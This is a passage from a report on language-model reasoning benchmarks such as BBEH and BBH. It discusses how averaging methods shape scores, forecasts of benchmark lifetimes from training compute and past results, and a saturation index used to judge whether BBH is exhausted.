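DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered far more questions correctly than the best general-purpose model, but its harmonic mean is lower. A harmonic mean can't be smaller than the lowest score that goes into it, so R1 must have scored below 7 per cent on at least one task. OpenAI's o3-mini has similar figures under both averages, so it had no comparably low score on any task.

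The harmonic mean suits a benchmark of general reasoning, because a model that fails completely at one kind of problem isn't a general reasoner. But it also gives a few tasks great influence over the result, and a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as writing its answer in a format the scoring software doesn't recognise. The micro average is easier to understand and less affected by such failures.

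The abstract of the paper's February 2025 version gave harmonic means, 9.8 and 44.8 per cent, while the version that Kazemi and colleagues published at a conference that July gave micro averages, 23.9 and 54.2 per cent. The experiment was the same, but someone who compared the two abstracts without knowing that the type of average had changed would think that the best general-purpose model had more than doubled its score in five months.

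### BBEH scores since February 2025

The highest score from a developer's own report is 74.4 per cent, for Gemma 4 31B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) labels it as a micro average, so it is comparable with o3-mini's 54.2 per cent. The best reported score rose by about 20 points in 17 months and is now close to Codex's BBH score from October 2022.

| Model | BBEH, micro average |
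|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% |

The jump from 19.3 to 74.4 per cent between models of similar size from two generations overstates the effect of better training alone. All the Gemma 4 models answered in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning first. Gemma 3 27B answered without it, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Still, Gemma 4 12B came within about a point of o3-mini, the best model in the original evaluation. Gemma 4 E2B, with an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters, slightly outscored Gemma 3 27B.

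Contamination is less of a worry for BBEH than it was for BBH, though it is not ruled out. Gemma 4's pre-training data ends in January 2025, a month before BBEH appeared, and Google DeepMind filtered out benchmark questions. These precautions are incomplete, because some of BBEH's source material is older than the cutoff, and the cutoff does not apply to later training in following instructions and reasoning.

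Stronger models than Gemma 4 31B were available by mid-2026, and the best of them could probably have scored above 74.4 per cent on BBEH. On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so its ranking is only a rough guide to reasoning.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still states that even the strongest reasoning models "attain only modest scores" on the benchmark. That was out of date by the micro average, but the paper uses the adjusted harmonic mean, which it calls the official method. Google DeepMind has not published a harmonic mean for Gemma 4, and it can't be worked out from the model's score of 74.4 per cent. For example, a model that scored 1 per cent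 on one task and about 78 per cent on each of the other 22 would have a micro average of roughly 74 but an unadjusted harmonic mean of only 18.

Low scores can also come from the test procedure. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* ran BBEH on several downloadable models in June 2026 and recorded how often the test software could not find an answer in a model's response. The last column below divides each model's accuracy by the share of its responses that contained a readable answer.

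| Model | Accuracy | Harmonic mean | No readable answer | Accuracy where readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 46% |

The three models score equally well on plain accuracy, and Llama scores best on the harmonic mean. But when Skywork-OR1 and GPT-OSS gave a readable answer, they were right about twice as often as Llama. Both are reasoning models that wrote eight or nine times as much text per question. They may have failed to finish mostly on the hardest questions, in which case the last column overstates how good they are. But about half or more of their lost marks came from responses with no readable answer, and a longer output limit or a more tolerant marking program might recover some of those marks without any change to the model.

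## Forecasting how long a benchmark will last

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* is the nearest thing to a forecast of BIG-bench's lifetime. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published it in June 2023, eight months after BBH appeared. The paper estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach human level. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

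### Extrapolating from training compute

Epoch AI collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. It used a scaling law, a formula that takes a model's number of parameters and amount of training text and estimates how well the model predicts text. It then calculated the smallest amount of compute that could produce an equally good model, and called this "scaled compute". By this measure Chinchilla ranks above Gopher, although DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train both.

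Epoch AI then plotted benchmark scores against scaled compute and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. To test the method, it fitted the curve without the results of the models with the most compute, then used the curve to predict those results. The average error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI extended the curve beyond the models of 2023 and expected scores to pass human level, which it set at 80 per cent, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated about a 90 per cent chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

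An average error of 6 points is small for a score, but it could put a forecast of how long a benchmark will last out by many months. Six points either side of 80 per cent covers 74 to 86, which is almost the whole gap between Codex's score in October 2022 and Claude 3 Opus's in March 2024.

The method also works worst when a benchmark is new, which is when its builders most want to know how long it will last. Epoch AI found that the method needs some existing progress, because a curve fitted only to low scores is a poor guide to a steep rise. Averages over many tasks were easier to predict than single tasks. The error was below 10 per cent on more than half of the individual tasks but much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice ones.

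### Checking the forecast against later scores

Epoch AI described its forecast as being about BIG-bench, but its chart of the fitted curve shows BBH, so the 80 per cent figure probably refers to BBH. On BBH, 80 per cent is between the scores of the average and the best human raters.

The summary omits the type of prompt, which greatly affects the score. In October 2022, Codex was 23 points short of the threshold with answer-only prompts and 6 points short with chain-of-thought prompts.

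Models using chain-of-thought prompts had passed 80 per cent by March 2024 at the latest, nine months after the forecast, when Anthropic reported 86.8 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The forecast is hard to check for answer-only prompts, because the main scores that developers reported for their leading models in 2024 used chain-of-thought examples.

The chain-of-thought result does not confirm the compute estimate either. Anthropic did not publish the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, so its position on Epoch AI's curve is unknown. The compute needed for a given score may also have fallen, since the much smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had matched Claude 3 Opus on BBH by October 2024. Better data, better training methods and contamination can all reduce that compute.

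### Why a compute threshold is not a date

To turn 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how quickly developers will increase their training compute. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. PaLM, a convenient starting point, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, so by that estimate it used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's threshold is about 24 times as high, and its 90 per cent level is about 200 times as high.

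The table shows when the largest training runs would reach each level if they started from PaLM in April 2022 and grew at a constant rate. The growth rates are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the dates depend on them.

| Assumed growth in compute per year | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Late 2026 | Late 2029 |
| 4 times | Mid-2024 | Early 2026 |
| 10 times | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 |

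The same compute forecast is consistent with dates more than three years apart for the lower threshold and more than five years apart for the higher one. The calculation also favors PaLM, whose scaled compute is lower than its raw total because it trained on little text for its size.

Forecasters have disagreed widely about how much developers would spend. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a 2022 tournament in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong general forecasting records) expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The blog's own forecast was that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Two people who accepted Epoch AI's curve could still disagree by years about when BBH would become easy because they expected different budgets.

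### Filling gaps and predicting new models

Another approach is to learn from past test results. Ye and colleagues gathered 56,143 records from BIG-bench, each giving a model's family, its number of parameters, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt and the score. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other four items.

They measured the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained. Perfect predictions would explain 100 per cent, and always guessing the average score would explain none. When they hid records at random, the network's predictions explained more than 95 per cent. In a harder test, where they hid every result for certain combinations of model families and tasks, the network's predictions still explained 86 per cent.

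These figures are impressive but give little indication of how well the network would predict future results. A model's score on a task with two examples is easy to guess if the records include its scores with one and three. Even in the harder test, the training data included the hidden model families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the hidden tasks, so the network was still filling gaps in existing records.

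Ye and colleagues also ran a test closer to real forecasting, in which they hid all the results for the largest model in a family and predicted them from everything else:

| Hidden results | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Random records | More than 95% |
| Combinations of model families and tasks | 86% |
| All results with three examples in the prompt | 93% |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 70% |
| Largest PaLM model | 15% |

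For the largest PaLM model, the predictions were hardly better than guessing the average, with a typical error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This model also beat the average human rater on 65 per cent of BIG-bench tasks, so the method was weakest on one of the models that mattered most for the benchmark's lifetime.

Predictions for a new model improve when they draw on a few of its own results. When the researchers added a tenth of the hidden PaLM results to the training data, the share of variation explained rose from 15 to 68 per cent. A developer could therefore test a new model on a sample of tasks and estimate its scores on the rest, but only once the model exists.

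The effects of new methods are even harder to forecast than those of increases in model size. A forecaster can extrapolate along the number of parameters, but chain-of-thought prompting has no such scale, and the records describe a prompt only by how many examples it contains. Fitting the data could not have revealed that writing out the steps would add 17 points to Codex's BBH score, because nothing in the data represented written steps. Ye and colleagues suggested adding this kind of prompting to later versions of the data.

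### What forecasters expected in 2021

There seems to be no public forecast that put a date on human parity or saturation for BIG-bench or BBH. The closest substitute is a contest on other benchmarks. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that any AI system would have achieved by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the predictions with the results:

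| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on both language benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, and both results fell far in the tails of their forecasts. They overestimated progress on recognizing altered images, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. One participant thought this might explain why the MMLU result was outside their range, but not why the MATH result was.

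The MATH forecast was also very sensitive to the deadline. The score of 50.3 per cent came from Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developers published the result on the day the contest closed. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. Because scores can stay flat for a year and then jump by 43 points, the accuracy of any forecast for a fixed date depends partly on when developers publish their results.

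*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. According to Planned Obsolescence, the paper concluded that substantial progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". It was largely right about what was missing, but the improvements arrived within about eighteen months.

Forecasts for the next year were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the best scores in June 2023 were within the range he had expected on both MATH and MMLU. Metaculus, an online forecasting community, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again. At one point their median forecast was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

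Steinhardt listed the improvements he thought likely, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many points each would add. This approach can account for a new method if someone has already published an early version. He forgot that larger models would also train on more text. He also cautioned that two questions are a small sample.

### Whether BBH is saturated

Forecasting a benchmark's lifetime also requires defining when it ends. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They name BBH as one of several expert-made benchmarks that have stayed unsaturated despite long use.

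This is surprising for a test on which models score 93 per cent. The explanation lies in how their index works. It starts with the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅, and divides it by an estimate of the random error in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

Here n is the number of questions. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²). If the top five models have almost the same score, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. If their scores are far apart, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value below 0.3 low and a value of 0.7 or more high.

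The ordinary formula for random error would divide by n, the number of questions. The researchers divided by the square root of n instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of BBH with 6,509 questions. The researchers' formula treats that version as if it had only about 81.

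The next table illustrates the index with assumed scores and does not reproduce the researchers' calculation for BBH. The top row uses the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

| Assumed case | Questions | Best score | Fifth score | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH with published scores from 2024 | 6,509 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| Same scores on a short test | 200 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
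| BBH with five closely matched models | 6,509 | 93.1% | 92.0% | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The 2024 scores give a low index, which agrees with the verdict that BBH is unsaturated. That verdict depends on which models are in the top five. The leading developers' scores in this report's BBH history end in October 2024. If those developers had kept testing their best models on BBH, five or more models might now score above 92 per cent, and the index would be very high. The top five scores may still be spread out because developers stopped adding results near the top. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or selective reporting can affect the index.

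The index also does not measure how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79 per cent on it. The researchers describe this as stagnation, since better models may still get scores that differ from one another. BBH has a low index although its scores are near the ceiling.

### Age, size and secrecy

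Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that make benchmarks last. When they considered all the features together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but this trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. The same assumed scores give an index of 0.17 on a test with 6,509 questions and 0.73 on one with 200. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, but the result does not show that long tests stay difficult for longer. The saturation categories also depend on the formula. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category.

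The study found no sign that keeping test questions secret made benchmarks last longer, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Secrecy can reduce contamination, but models can still get better at the skill a benchmark tests.

### Later tests meant to last

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, was meant to stay difficult as models improved. The best score on the full set was 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. The leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

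Despite rapid progress, the exam was still useful for comparing models when Akhtar and colleagues calculated its index. The top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was only 0.22.

Researchers also put a lot of effort into making Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark last. But the host of an Epoch AI podcast said that such benchmarks seemed to be nearing saturation within one or two years.

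Stanford HAI states in the highlights of the AI Index that models saturate tests within months, even when the tests were intended to be challenging for years. The main text gives harder tests a useful life of "only a few years". Each description fits some benchmarks, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to spend a year building one.

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argued in the same Epoch AI podcast that saturation is less alarming than it seems. Burnham's example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. He said it took about two years to saturate, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. Experts had written the questions and tested them on one another, which was expensive but made the benchmark last longer.

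They also argued that a saturated benchmark still provides information. If models solve a new test on the day it appears, researchers learn that the models have an ability they were unsure about before. Better information about models becomes more valuable as the models become more capable, so it may be worth paying more for each new benchmark. This argument works well for people who want to know what current models can do, but it helps less with the original purpose of BIG-bench, because researchers can't extrapolate a trend from scores that have reached their ceiling.

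Burnham recommended testing a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. Adamczewski preferred tasks whose difficulty can increase almost without limit. In his benchmark MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The original programs range from tiny utilities to software with about 100,000 lines of code. Even so, models could do many of the early tasks before he released the benchmark, and he declined to predict how long the hardest ones would last.
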